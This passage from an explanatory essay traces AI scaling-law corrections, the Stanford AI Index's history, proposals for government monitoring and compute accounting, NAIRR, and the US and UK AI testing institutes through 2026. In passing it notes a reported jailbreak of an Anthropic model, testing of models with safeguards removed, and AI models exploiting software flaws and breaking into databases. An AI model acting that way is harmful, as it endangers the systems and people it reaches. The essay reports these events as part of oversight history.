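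The two explanations overlap, since both involve parts of the network that are negligible in a large model but dominate a small one. Pearce and Song attributed most of the error to how OpenAI counted parameters, while Porian and colleagues found that the training settings mattered about as much. Either way, small errors at the bottom of the range changed the slope of the line, which produced a large error when labs extended it to models a hundred times bigger. OpenAI had left out the embeddings because the lines looked better without them, and the neat fits gave no sign of the problem.

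The trend in loss itself continued to hold. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published scaling studies and finds that nearly all of them report an exponent of about 0.05 for loss against compute when they fit a pure power law, the same as OpenAI in 2020. The forecast was good because labs kept training models in roughly the way the forecasters had assumed, but it only covered that way of training, not the lowest loss possible with the same compute.

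Chinchilla also removes most of the contradiction that OpenAI had found between its own scaling laws. If training tokens grow as the square root of compute, as Chinchilla recommends, the 2020 data law allows the loss to fall as compute^−0.048, almost exactly as fast as the compute law predicts. OpenAI had predicted that the two laws would conflict at 10,000 petaflop/s-days largely because it recommended training on too little text.

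The Chinchilla study had errors of its own. The range it reported for the exponent under its third method, 0.454 to 0.455, is implausibly narrow for a few hundred noisy training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points and got noticeably different constants. These shrink the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla by nearly half, though Chinchilla is still predicted to perform better. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data again and found that the true range was more than forty times wider than the published one. It also reproduced the narrow range with a common shortcut, in which every repeat of the calculation starts from the answer already fitted to the original data instead of from scratch.

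These corrections change the stated precision more than the advice. The 2026 reanalysis still puts the exponent at about 0.50. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) deliberately altered the models' parameter counts in four ways and found that the main results withstood sizable errors, although some systematic errors could make the best ratio of tokens to parameters change with compute.

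### Reinforcement learning and inference

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 cover pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Labs now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program rewards successful answers. Researchers usually measure the result as a pass rate, the share of problems solved. A pass rate has to level off because it can't exceed 100 percent.

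Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore replaced the power law with an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^B)

Progress is slow at first, speeds up, and then flattens near the ceiling. At the midpoint, the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A lab can use the formula to separate changes to a training method that raise the ceiling from those that only get the model there sooner. The researchers usually had to leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run to get stable fits.

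*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that most research groups can't afford to train until the curve flattens, so they have little evidence of where the ceiling is. It compares the S-curve with a simpler rule in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the data almost perfectly. Their predictions were highly reliable in mathematics up to about twice the compute in the fitted data, but varied more in coding and planning. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss across a 10,000-fold gap in compute. The comparison isn't quite fair, because loss is smoother than a pass rate, but planners can predict much less far ahead in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

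Labs can also improve answers by using more compute at inference, when the finished model runs. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested several ways of doing this on eight open models with between 7 and 235 billion parameters. The best achievable performance rose steadily with the compute budget, but the best method depended on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the budget.

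A single scaling law for inference is hard to write because a model can use extra compute in several ways. It can reason for longer, produce many answers and vote among them, or search through partial solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues that these methods fail in different ways and have different computing requirements, so researchers shouldn't plot them all against one "budget" as if they were interchangeable.

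Inference also changes the best way to train. The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but a larger model costs more each time it answers a question. A smaller model can make more attempts for the same money. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes the pretraining budget and the number of attempts together, and finds that it is better to "overtrain," using a smaller model and more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

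## Lab researchers and the Stanford AI Index

The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University, is for a broader audience than Kaplan and his colleagues' scaling laws, which were written for people who train models. Its intended readers include officials, executives and journalists. The report charts a wide range of AI data, from conference attendance to the price of robot arms. Jack Clark helped steer it from the beginning, first as an OpenAI employee and later as a co-founder of Anthropic.

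### Who started it and who ran it

The Index began inside the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which Stanford launched in December 2014. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) describes AI100 as a plan to assess the field periodically for a century. AI100's first report, in September 2016, examined eight areas of city life that AI was starting to affect. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, thought such discussions of AI lacked data. When the first Index came out, Stanford News (2017) quoted him as saying, "In many ways, we are flying blind." He had recruited Clark, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International as a steering committee.

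The second edition, *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018), listed nine committee members. Most were academics, and the others were Clark, James Manyika of McKinsey's research arm and Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies had founded. The same nine oversaw the next edition. Clark also spoke for the project in public. In *The Artificial Intelligence Index*, Maguire (2020) interviewed him and called the index arguably the most complete report on the state of AI.

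Clark and Perrault were co-directors by March 2021, when Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). The committee page listed Clark's affiliations as the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and the Global Partnership on AI. It didn't mention that he was starting an AI company, Anthropic, which announced its first large funding round two months later. HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) listed him under Anthropic and the OECD and credited him as a contributor to all five chapters. He was still on the committee for HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), and by 2026 he was an ordinary member.

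Deep Ganguli was on the Index's 2021 committee as a Stanford employee. He had left the committee by March 2022, and that year he was first author of Anthropic's paper on predictability and surprise. Michael Sellitto, who helped organize the Index's 2019 workshop, was a Stanford member of the committee in 2021 and 2022. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) thank both men, along with Clark and dozens of others, for help with Anthropic's study of how people use its models.

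Two of the nine committee members in 2018 worked for an AI lab or another company. In 2022, four of nine members were affiliated with one: Clark with Anthropic, Manyika with Google, Juan Carlos Niebles with Salesforce, and Shoham with AI21 Labs, which developed the language model Jurassic-1.

Mishra and colleagues thank six sponsors of the AI Index: McKinsey, Google, OpenAI, Genpact, PwC and AI21 Labs. McKinsey and OpenAI each employed a member of the Index's committee at the time, and Shoham, who chaired the committee, later listed AI21 Labs as an affiliation. MIT IDE's *2019 AI Report Tracks Profound Growth* counts more than 35 sponsors and data contributors altogether.

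### What each edition measured

Every edition from 2018 to 2022 counted papers, jobs and investment. The editions differed more in how they tracked technical progress and ethics:

| Edition | Benchmark scores | Training time and cost | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Vision and language | Training speed | No section of its own |
| December 2019 | Images, video, language, reasoning, commercial translation | Time, cost and OpenAI's compute trend | Ethics words in paper titles, topics of news stories |
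| March 2021 | A longer chapter, with new analyses of theorem proving and logic problems | Results from two training-speed contests | A chapter, with few benchmarks to report |
| March 2022 | Ten main benchmarks, plus more general game-playing | Changes in time and cost since 2018 | A chapter of tests for toxicity and bias |

Shoham and colleagues admitted that the 2017 edition was heavily skewed toward North America. For 2018 they added more countries, patents, downloads of robot software and two more benchmarks. They also tried out an "AI Vibrancy Index", which combined trends in academia and industry to measure how lively the field was.

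A year later, Perrault, Shoham and colleagues (2019) used three times as many datasets for *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report*. They thought single rankings of countries were too tricky, so they published an online tool that let users set the parameters for comparing countries on 34 indicators.

They also reported that the time needed to train an image classifier on rented computers had fallen from about three hours in October 2017 to 88 seconds in July 2019. That is a 120-fold drop, but the 88-second figure came from a different contest with a different accuracy target. A lab can also cut training time by using more chips, without doing any less computation. Cost is a better measure, and it fell from $2,323 to about $12 in 11 months. The drop was probably so steep in large part because the first entry took 13 days to train. In the 2022 edition, Stanford HAI reported that the cost of training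 an image classifier had fallen by only 63.6 percent since 2018, which is less than threefold.

Stanford surveyed more than 140 readers for the 2021 edition of the AI Index. They wanted more on technical performance, more data on diversity and ethics, and easier comparisons between countries, and the Index expanded all three. It also dropped its separate chapters on conferences, autonomous systems and public perception, a change the survey explains less well.

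The treatment of ethics changed the most. In 2019 Perrault and colleagues relied partly on searching the titles of 110,108 papers for ethics-related words, which measures how much researchers talk about ethics. In 2021 Stanford HAI reported that the field generally lacked benchmarks for ethics. The 2022 edition had a chapter of test results. In one test, which tried to elicit toxic text, a 280-billion-parameter model from 2021 produced 29 percent more of it than a 117-million-parameter model from 2018.

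### How OpenAI's compute trend got in

In December 2019 the trend from "AI and Compute" filled two pages of the AI Index, under the heading "Computational Capacity", and was one of three highlights from the chapter on technical performance. It probably reached the Index through Clark, who sat on the Index's committee and had co-written OpenAI's addendum on older systems a month earlier.

Perrault and colleagues summarized OpenAI's method accurately and sent readers to the blog post for details. Their full entry refers to "the largest AI training runs". The highlight, which far more people would have read, omits that phrase and says that compute had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. A reader could easily have taken this to describe AI research in general.

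The trend was also out of date. The newest systems in OpenAI's data were from late 2017, and the addendum had added only older ones. The Index was therefore describing growth as continuing two years after its data stopped, and Lyzhov later argued that the trend itself had ended around when the data did. The Index promised yearly updates, but it had taken this result from a blog post that OpenAI hadn't promised to keep updating.

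The same chapter ends with a list of open questions, including how to measure the efficiency of AI systems as well as their capability. Hernandez and Brown published "AI and Efficiency" five months later.

### The workshop of October 2019

The Index held a workshop on measuring AI at Stanford on 30 October 2019, with over 40 presentations. Susan Athey, a Stanford economist, opened the day with a problem familiar to economists, which is that the outcomes people care about can take ten years to appear, so researchers need short-term measures that predict them. Mishra and colleagues wrote up the presentations in September 2020 and sorted the difficulties into six challenges.

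The most basic problem was defining AI. Yoan Mantha of the company Element AI had counted the world's AI specialists in two ways. There were 22,400 authors at 21 leading conferences, up 19 percent in a year, and 36,524 people on LinkedIn who claimed a doctorate and the right skills, up 66 percent since the previous year's survey. Estimates of how fast the workforce was growing therefore depended on the method. Companies were also hard to classify. Daria Mehra of the data firm Quid separated those that make AI from those that use it and from "posers" that only mention it in their descriptions.

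Another challenge was to work out what contributes to technical progress. Contests usually credit only the overall winner, and Lars Kotthoff of the University of Wyoming thought this ignored useful work. He proposed the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Suppose program A solves 90 of 100 problems, and program B solves only 50, including the 10 that A can't. Together they solve all 100. The Shapley value averages what each program adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

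A: (90 + 50) / 2 = 70

B: (50 + 10) / 2 = 30

B lost the contest but gets credit for 30 problems. Kotthoff also had a version that accounts for the order in which the systems were invented. If A came first, A gets credit for 90 problems and B for 10. The 2021 Index, to which Kotthoff contributed, used metrics of this kind for theorem proving and logic problems.

The third challenge was how to use publication data, which is plentiful but easy to inflate. Researchers at Microsoft described a database that ranks papers and journals roughly the way a search engine ranks web pages. Predatory journals, which publish nearly anything for a fee, look much like spam websites in this system, so the software can give them less weight no matter how many papers they publish.

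Researchers had mostly indirect evidence of AI's economic effects. Daniel Rock of MIT estimated from LinkedIn profiles which firms employed people with AI skills. He found that those firms' market value rose by roughly 4 to 7 percent when Google released TensorFlow, its free software for building neural networks. But market value reflects what investors expect. Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School pointed out that many corporate AI projects were still trials, so even good data on who was using AI might not yet correlate with any measurable benefit.

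Social benefits were the fifth problem. Monique Tuin of McKinsey presented a library of about 160 ways to use AI for social good, covering all 17 of the United Nations' development goals. Her team had found deployments for only about a third of these uses. The 2019 Index states in its highlights that AI "can contribute" to every goal, which is true of the library but doesn't measure anything AI had done.

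The last challenge was measuring the risks of deployed systems. Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots explained that governments classify much of the information about autonomous weapons, and suggested counting phrases such as "killer robots" in the news instead. Such counts would track public worry much better than the weapons themselves. Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation suggested licensing military AI systems the way people are licensed, but said that the necessary tests weren't mature enough. Nobody knew, for example, how much a system could learn before it needed a new license.

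### Easy numbers and missing ones

Rachel Thomas of the University of San Francisco came closest to criticizing the Index itself. In her talk on the problem with metrics at the same workshop, she argued that people measure what is easy instead of what matters. In the highlights of the 2019 edition, for example, Perrault and colleagues present an eightfold rise since 2014 in attendance at a workshop for women in machine learning as part of an effort to include more women in the field. They also report that women's share of new AI doctorates in the United States had stayed at about 20 percent since 2010. The attendance figure is accurate, but the share of doctorates is much better evidence of whether the field was changing.

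Benchmark scores were easy to collect too, because researchers published them, but they didn't stay useful for long. The language benchmark GLUE came out in May 2018, and the Index added it that December. By June 2019 AI systems scored higher than non-expert humans. A harder version, SuperGLUE, had already come out, and within five months a Google model was less than one point below the human score. Sam Bowman of New York University, whose group built both tests, told the Index that researchers were solving hard tasks "just about as fast as we can dream them up". He added that they still hadn't solved language understanding in any satisfying way. By 2022 the best systems outscored people on SuperGLUE, and on a harder test of everyday reasoning the human lead had shrunk from 9 points to 1 in two years.

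The AI Index had serious gaps. None of its four editions had a chapter on safety tests, meaning tests of whether a system could help someone cause serious harm or might escape its developers' control. To measure real-world use, the Index relied on job advertisements, mentions of AI in company earnings calls and a McKinsey survey in which 58 percent of large companies said they had adopted AI somewhere in the business. These sources showed that companies were interested in AI but gave little information about what their systems did. The Index also mostly left out unpublished systems. Its chart of ImageNet scores, for instance, came from published papers, so if a lab kept its best model to itself, that model would not have appeared in the chart.

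Shoham told VentureBeat, for *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research investment and impact* (2019), that the group had set out "to be religious about the quality and objectivity of the data". The published findings mostly support him and suggest that the companies involved did not shape the selection to protect the industry. The Index reported in 2019 that only 13 percent of large companies were doing anything about unfairness in their algorithms, and in 2021 that companies considered AI ethics less important than researchers and civil society did. In 2022, with an Anthropic co-founder as co-director, it included the growing toxicity of large language models among its main findings. It also warned that nine of the ten best benchmark results relied on extra training data, which favored companies with huge datasets.

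Companies had more influence over which data existed. The Index's staff couldn't order a census of AI, so they used what firms had already collected for their own purposes. LinkedIn could supply hiring data because its users listed their jobs on the site. The Index normally included a country only if LinkedIn covered about 40 percent of its workforce, but made exceptions for China and India because of their economic importance. Intento, a startup whose software gives customers access to many translation systems, supplied the count of commercial ones. Nobody had a similar business reason to count accidents, or to test unreleased models and share the results.

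### Use by governments, and the recent editions

The OECD's AI policy website carried *Introducing the AI Index 2019 Report*, and Clark drew on the project when he testified to Congress that year. The European Commission's research center and a scientist at NIST supplied data or advice for the 2021 edition, and officials from Singapore, the Commission and the International Monetary Fund attended the workshop. This is good evidence that officials knew about the Index, but it is much harder to show that the Index changed a decision, because that would require linking a particular policy to one of its figures.

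In the introduction to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the Index's staff write that governments around the world rely on it. The co-chairs, Perrault and Yolanda Gil, write that the 2025 edition documented AI's arrival as a mainstream force, and they describe the new one as an account of what happened next. Its nine chapters cover research, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. Science and medicine have separate chapters for the first time.

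The committee has doubled to 18 people, after Stanford HAI (2026) announced six new members in January. Five of the 18 are affiliated with a company, a smaller share than in 2022. Most of the named data suppliers are still businesses: GitHub, LinkedIn, McKinsey, Quid, the job-market firm Lightcast and the talent-data firm Zeki. The other is Epoch AI, and one of its researchers contributed to the chapter that covers training compute. In 2019, the Index had depended on OpenAI for that subject.

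Some of the earlier gaps in the data have narrowed. Stanford HAI now counts AI incidents, which rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, and estimates that 53 percent of people use generative AI. Companies have also begun to publish their own usage data, as Anthropic does in its Economic Index. But leading developers' reporting on safety and fairness tests remains patchy, though nearly all of them report how capable their models are. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, scores rose from 60 percent of the human baseline to nearly 100 percent in one year.

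Unpublished information is a bigger problem than it was in 2019. Companies produced over 90 percent of notable models in 2025, and they increasingly withhold parameter counts, dataset sizes and training code. Without those details, outsiders can't do the calculation for these models that Amodei and Hernandez did for AlexNet.

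## The proposal that governments monitor AI development

The AI Index could only chart what companies and researchers chose to release. Jack Clark co-directed its March 2021 edition. That August, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, he and Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk proposed that governments gather information about AI themselves.

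Whittlestone and Clark worried about an information gap between governments and AI companies. Officials kept learning about products only after companies had released them. Their examples included face recognition from firms such as Clearview AI, deepfake videos, and recommendation systems that radicalized people on platforms such as YouTube.

The proposal called for governments to monitor AI continuously instead of measuring it once, partly so that officials could compare trends. For example, if AI for attacking computer systems were improving faster than AI for defending them, a government could put more money into defense.

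### What governments would track

The proposal covers both AI systems already in use and the research that might lead to new ones.

Officials would test systems in use for harmful bias, robustness (whether a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions) and abilities that people could misuse. If no suitable test existed, the government could pay for one. For instance, it could fund recordings of regional accents to test whether speech recognition works equally well for all of them.

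To monitor research, officials would count papers, follow benchmark scores and track the supply of data, computing and money. They could also combine measures, such as scores on ImageNet and on harder versions of it. One harder version is made of photographs that AI systems tend to get wrong, and another of cartoons, sculptures and other renderings. If scores rose quickly on ordinary ImageNet but slowly on these, image recognition would be improving faster than it was becoming reliable.

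Robotics was harder to measure. Amazon held a yearly contest from 2015 to 2017 in which robots picked items off shelves and put them away. Whittlestone and Clark understood that Amazon ended it because progress had been slower than the company hoped. A company has little reason to keep paying for a contest that shows slow progress, even though a government planning for automation would want that information.

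They listed six uses for the results:

| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| Checking that products obey the law | Retesting a system after its developer updates it |
| Ranking products | A label for efficient AI systems, like the Energy Star label on appliances |
| Standardizing impact assessments | Agreed measures of safety, fairness and robustness |
| Comparing countries | Finding research groups that span two countries and could share funding |
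| Directing research money | Funding a field where scores are rising but few people work |
| Early warning | Planning new forms of oversight when autonomous systems begin to work outside the lab |

Whittlestone and Clark recommended starting with small pilot projects. A government might keep a national record of harm caused by AI, track spending on AI in each industry, or work out which companies control the chips, data and skilled people. They also suggested contests to find flaws in widely used vision systems and a survey of which people AI datasets leave out. Each pilot needed a department that wanted its results, they warned, or a government could easily end up with a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government".

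"Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development" proposed keeping the core of the work inside government, though universities and companies could do some of it under contract. Government staff would know which questions policymakers needed answered, and would build up technical skills that other departments could use. The government could also reuse its own data and tools when its questions changed. Outside projects can close at any time, as happened with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's notebook of AI progress.

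### From one audit to continuous testing

Face recognition was the proposal's most developed example. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of bias in commercial systems, built on a dataset and methods from NIST. In 2019, NIST tested over a hundred systems itself and published an extra 1,200 pages of analysis that identified problems in particular products.

Both studies tested systems at one point in time, and companies often update their software. A system that passes a test in January may fail it in June, after retraining on new photographs. Whittlestone and Clark therefore wanted governments to test face recognition continuously. They expected companies to reduce the disparities in their products if the companies knew officials would keep testing for them.

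Face recognition is unusually easy to test, though, because the task is narrow, each answer is right or wrong, and testers can use the same photographs on every product. A language model does thousands of different things, and nobody has a complete list of them.

The proposal also limited governments to testing products that anyone could buy, using existing datasets, with no more access to a company than an ordinary customer would have. Companies, including Clark's employer, could accept this fairly easily, but it meant that officials could test a product only after its release. Whittlestone and Clark allowed an exception for security work, where companies and governments might share confidential information about emerging threats.

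### Compute as an early warning

Whittlestone and Clark thought governments could get earlier warning by monitoring where developers were using large amounts of compute. They wrote that for language models there was "a direct relationship" between the computation used in development and the potential for benefit or harm. A government that knew who was doing the largest training runs would therefore know who was likely to release the most capable systems.

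The proposal cited the scaling laws of 2020 to link the size of training runs to harm, but those laws predict loss, not harm. The weaker claim that the largest training runs deserve the most attention is easier to defend, and it is enough for an early-warning system.

Access to information was a bigger problem. Whittlestone and Clark suggested estimating compute from published papers, as Amodei and Hernandez had done for *AI and Compute*. This works only if developers publish enough detail, because using a model doesn't reveal its training compute. When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in 2023, a government following the 2021 plan would have had to guess. Later laws required developers to notify regulators when a model's training compute passed a threshold.

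### Precise accounting of compute

A year before the monitoring proposal, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) asked labs to count compute more carefully. Labs often reported how much compute they had used, but they had no standard way of counting it. The paper's large group of authors, which included Clark, Girish Sastry and Peter Eckersley, wanted outsiders to be able to check what AI companies said about their work.

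One difficulty in measuring compute is that a plain FLOP count, like the one in *AI and Compute*, treats 8-bit and 64-bit additions the same, although they make different demands on a chip. Projects may also mix several kinds of chip. If a project starts from a model that someone else has trained, it isn't obvious whose compute to count.

Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one lab account for a single project in great detail, including as much of the related computing as it could. An auditor could use such records to find work that a lab hadn't mentioned. For example, if a lab ran 1,000 chips for a month and the audited project accounted for 600 of them, the auditor would ask what the other 400 were doing.

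The group acknowledged that it didn't know whether a standard was possible, how to judge a pilot's success or who should see the reports. It opposed requiring every developer to do comprehensive accounting. It was optimistic mainly because computing was moving into a few companies' giant data centers, so a small number of firms could put a standard into practice for much of the field.

### Computing for universities

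Brundage and colleagues also asked governments to pay for much more computing power for academics. OpenAI's researchers had asked for this before, but mainly to support research. Brundage and colleagues now argued that academics have no financial stake in a company's claims and could check them if they had enough computing power. Academics could rebuild a commercial model, search it for faults, or test whether training it really took as much compute as its developer reported.

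In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues provided evidence of the gap. They took the data behind *AI and Compute*, added newer systems and sorted the training runs by the first author's employer. Their chart shows academia's share of compute-intensive results falling steadily while the compute used in the largest experiments grew more than 300,000-fold.

The classification understates academia's share by counting anyone with both a university and a company post as industry. It also overstates that share, because the team had no data on the models companies use for search, recommendations or self-driving cars. But the paper's examples show how far academia had fallen behind industry. A graduate student trained AlexNet on a desktop machine for a few thousand dollars, while training GPT-3 cost several million. In early 2022, the largest language models that academics could freely download had 6 to 20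 billion parameters, while companies were announcing models with 100 to 530 billion.

Ganguli and colleagues argued that governments could afford to close the gap. The Large Hadron Collider cost $5 billion to build, while training a model like GPT-3 cost between $1 million and $10 million. They suggested national research clouds, which would give academics free or cheap computing, and pointed to a US task force that was planning one.

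That plan became the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, or NAIRR. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024 and says it has supported more than 800 research projects since then. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure, Government Executive (2026) reported. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 NSF set up an operations center for NAIRR in San Diego, with $35 million over five years. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) describes a separate $100 million program that will initially support ten regional hubs. Congress had still not passed a law establishing NAIRR that September, though a bipartisan group of senators had reintroduced a bill to do so, according to MeriTalk.

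The operations center's budget works out to $7 million a year, about the cost of training GPT-3 at 2020 prices. It pays for coordination, a website and user support, while the computing comes from federal agencies, universities and more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Brundage and colleagues had warned against relying on companies, because how much they donate depends on how their business is doing. A researcher who uses a company's donated computing to check that company's claims also has a conflict of interest.

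NAIRR's purpose is broader than the one Brundage and colleagues had in mind. Bruch lists scientific discovery, workforce training and wider use of shared resources among its goals, along with AI security and trust. The program has helped hundreds of academic teams, but its published totals don't show how many were checking companies' claims.

### What governments built

Governments began setting up bodies to test AI in 2023. Britain created a taskforce that year and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when the United States announced an institute of the same name inside NIST. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

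CAISI mainly tests models with privileged access, which Whittlestone and Clark had ruled out. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, MeriTalk reported, and it has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under these new agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*. Testers need such versions, which ordinary customers can't get, to find out what a model could do if someone broke through its safeguards.

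President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, went further. It requires agencies to develop a classified process for assessing the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

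| | 2021 proposal | UK and US institutes | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials test | Products on sale | Leading models, often before release | Models with advanced cyber abilities |
| Main concerns | Bias, robustness, jobs, security | National security, including cyberattacks and weapons | Cybersecurity |
| Access | An ordinary customer's | Early versions, some without safeguards | Up to 30 days before other partners |
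| Results | Public rankings, among other uses | Partly public | Classified, shared with developers as appropriate |

The institutes give governments the in-house technical staff that the proposal called for. The British institute has also done some monitoring of the kind proposed in 2021, publishing a report in December 2025 on trends across two years of its own tests. But neither institute runs anything like the continuous public testing for bias that Whittlestone and Clark described in most detail.

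The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position, because it can demand information from developers and evaluate their models itself. CAISI's agreements are voluntary. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework resulting from the June order also leaves out open models, which anyone can download, including advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Whittlestone and Clark's older plan would have covered these models, and it suits them particularly well because a government can test an open model without anyone's agreement.

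Some of the proposed pilot projects now exist in some form. The US Census Bureau has regularly asked businesses since 2023 whether they use AI, which is close to the suggestion to track adoption by industry. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, provides for serious incidents to be reported to the state. That is narrower than a national record of AI harms, but it gives a government its own source of data.

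### Did the predictions come true?

Whittlestone and Clark predicted three developments in the coming years if governments didn't adopt such a plan. Companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to release harmful technology that governments had no tools to deal with. The information gap would widen, and officials caught by surprise would respond with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Companies would also pay for measurement that served their own commercial interests.

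These predictions are hard to score because they have no dates or numbers, and the paper predicts only "some version" of each outcome. Governments also began adopting parts of the plan in 2023, so the condition attached to the predictions no longer fully applies.

Harmful products did appear, but this prediction took little foresight because Whittlestone and Clark had listed several that already existed in 2021. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI models have since exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into external databases. It's much harder to show that companies were taking advantage of a lack of monitoring, or that more monitoring would have stopped them.

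The information gap did widen in at least one respect, because leading developers now disclose less about how they train their models. The best evidence of a hurried response comes from June 2026. Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which had to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the government's ban on foreigners using one of them "chaotic". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary, with no formal test or agreed threshold behind it. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, had apparently prompted the decision. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 under government pressure, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

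This broadly fits the prediction, although it was executive action and not lawmaking. It also poses a problem for the theory behind the prediction. By then the United States had a testing institute with an agreement to examine Anthropic's models, yet if Transformer's account is right, the government acted without a formal testing process. Having the ability to measure wasn't enough. Whittlestone and Clark had warned of this failure when they described a measurement body with poor connections to the rest of government.

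The voluntary framework hasn't made the process much clearer. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether participating companies could share models with other governments.

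California's SB 53 shows that governments can know less about AI than companies do without passing hasty laws. It requires companies to disclose how they manage risks and gives public bodies powers to verify what they say. The law lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise. Singer and colleagues describe it as a way to gather evidence before deciding on further rules, and report that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

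Companies did step in to fill the gap, as predicted. Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, publishes some of the best-known data on how people use AI, and the AI Index still gets most of its data from businesses. But "narrow commercial interests" is too harsh a description of all this work, because Anthropic's usage data is useful to economists and officials who couldn't otherwise get it. However, the company decides what to release, and a government couldn't continue the series if the company stopped.

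### Influence or resemblance?

There is little evidence that Whittlestone and Clark's proposal led to the institutes created two years later. Its clearest documented influence is on Ganguli and colleagues, who cited it when they asked governments to "measure and monitor" AI systems in use. Clark co-wrote both papers, so the citation doesn't show that the idea had spread far.

NIST's face recognition tests came before the proposal, and Whittlestone and Clark used them as a model. In 2023, NIST was an obvious place for the US government to put an AI testing institute, whether or not anyone had read the paper.

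Whittlestone and Clark thanked Matt Clifford for comments on their drafts, and in 2023 Clifford helped organize the Bletchley Park summit, where Britain launched its institute. They also thanked Ghazi Ahamat, who had written about checking AI systems for the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. These connections make it plausible that the proposal reached people working on AI policy in Britain, but they don't show that it changed anyone's mind. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had also given governments a much more pressing reason to act.

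The origins of the research resource are better documented, but they involve Stanford as well as OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues credited the idea of public funding for academic computing to several earlier advocates, including Sastry of OpenAI and the two directors of Stanford's AI institute, John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, who campaigned for a national research cloud. At the start of 2021, a year before Ganguli and colleagues published their chart, Congress ordered the creation of the task force that planned NAIRR. OpenAI's researchers were only part of the campaign, which universities had their own reasons to support.

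The rule on access is the strongest evidence that the institutes weren't copies of the 2021 plan. They started by asking companies for unreleased models and testing whether those models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, whereas an official following the plan would have started by buying products and testing them for bias.

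## Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

Government testers ask for models before release partly because developers can't predict everything a new model will be able to do. In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described this problem for policymakers. They argued that a developer can use scaling laws to forecast a large language model's overall loss before training it, but can't forecast which tasks the model will do well.

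Both claims can be true because loss is an average over every kind of text. The paper compares this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. Suppose one token in 100,000 of the test text is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses digits at random has a loss of about 2.3 on those tokens. If a larger model gets them all right, that lowers its overall loss by only 0.000023. The change is too small to see on a scaling-law chart, even though only the larger model can do arithmetic.

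### Three jumps

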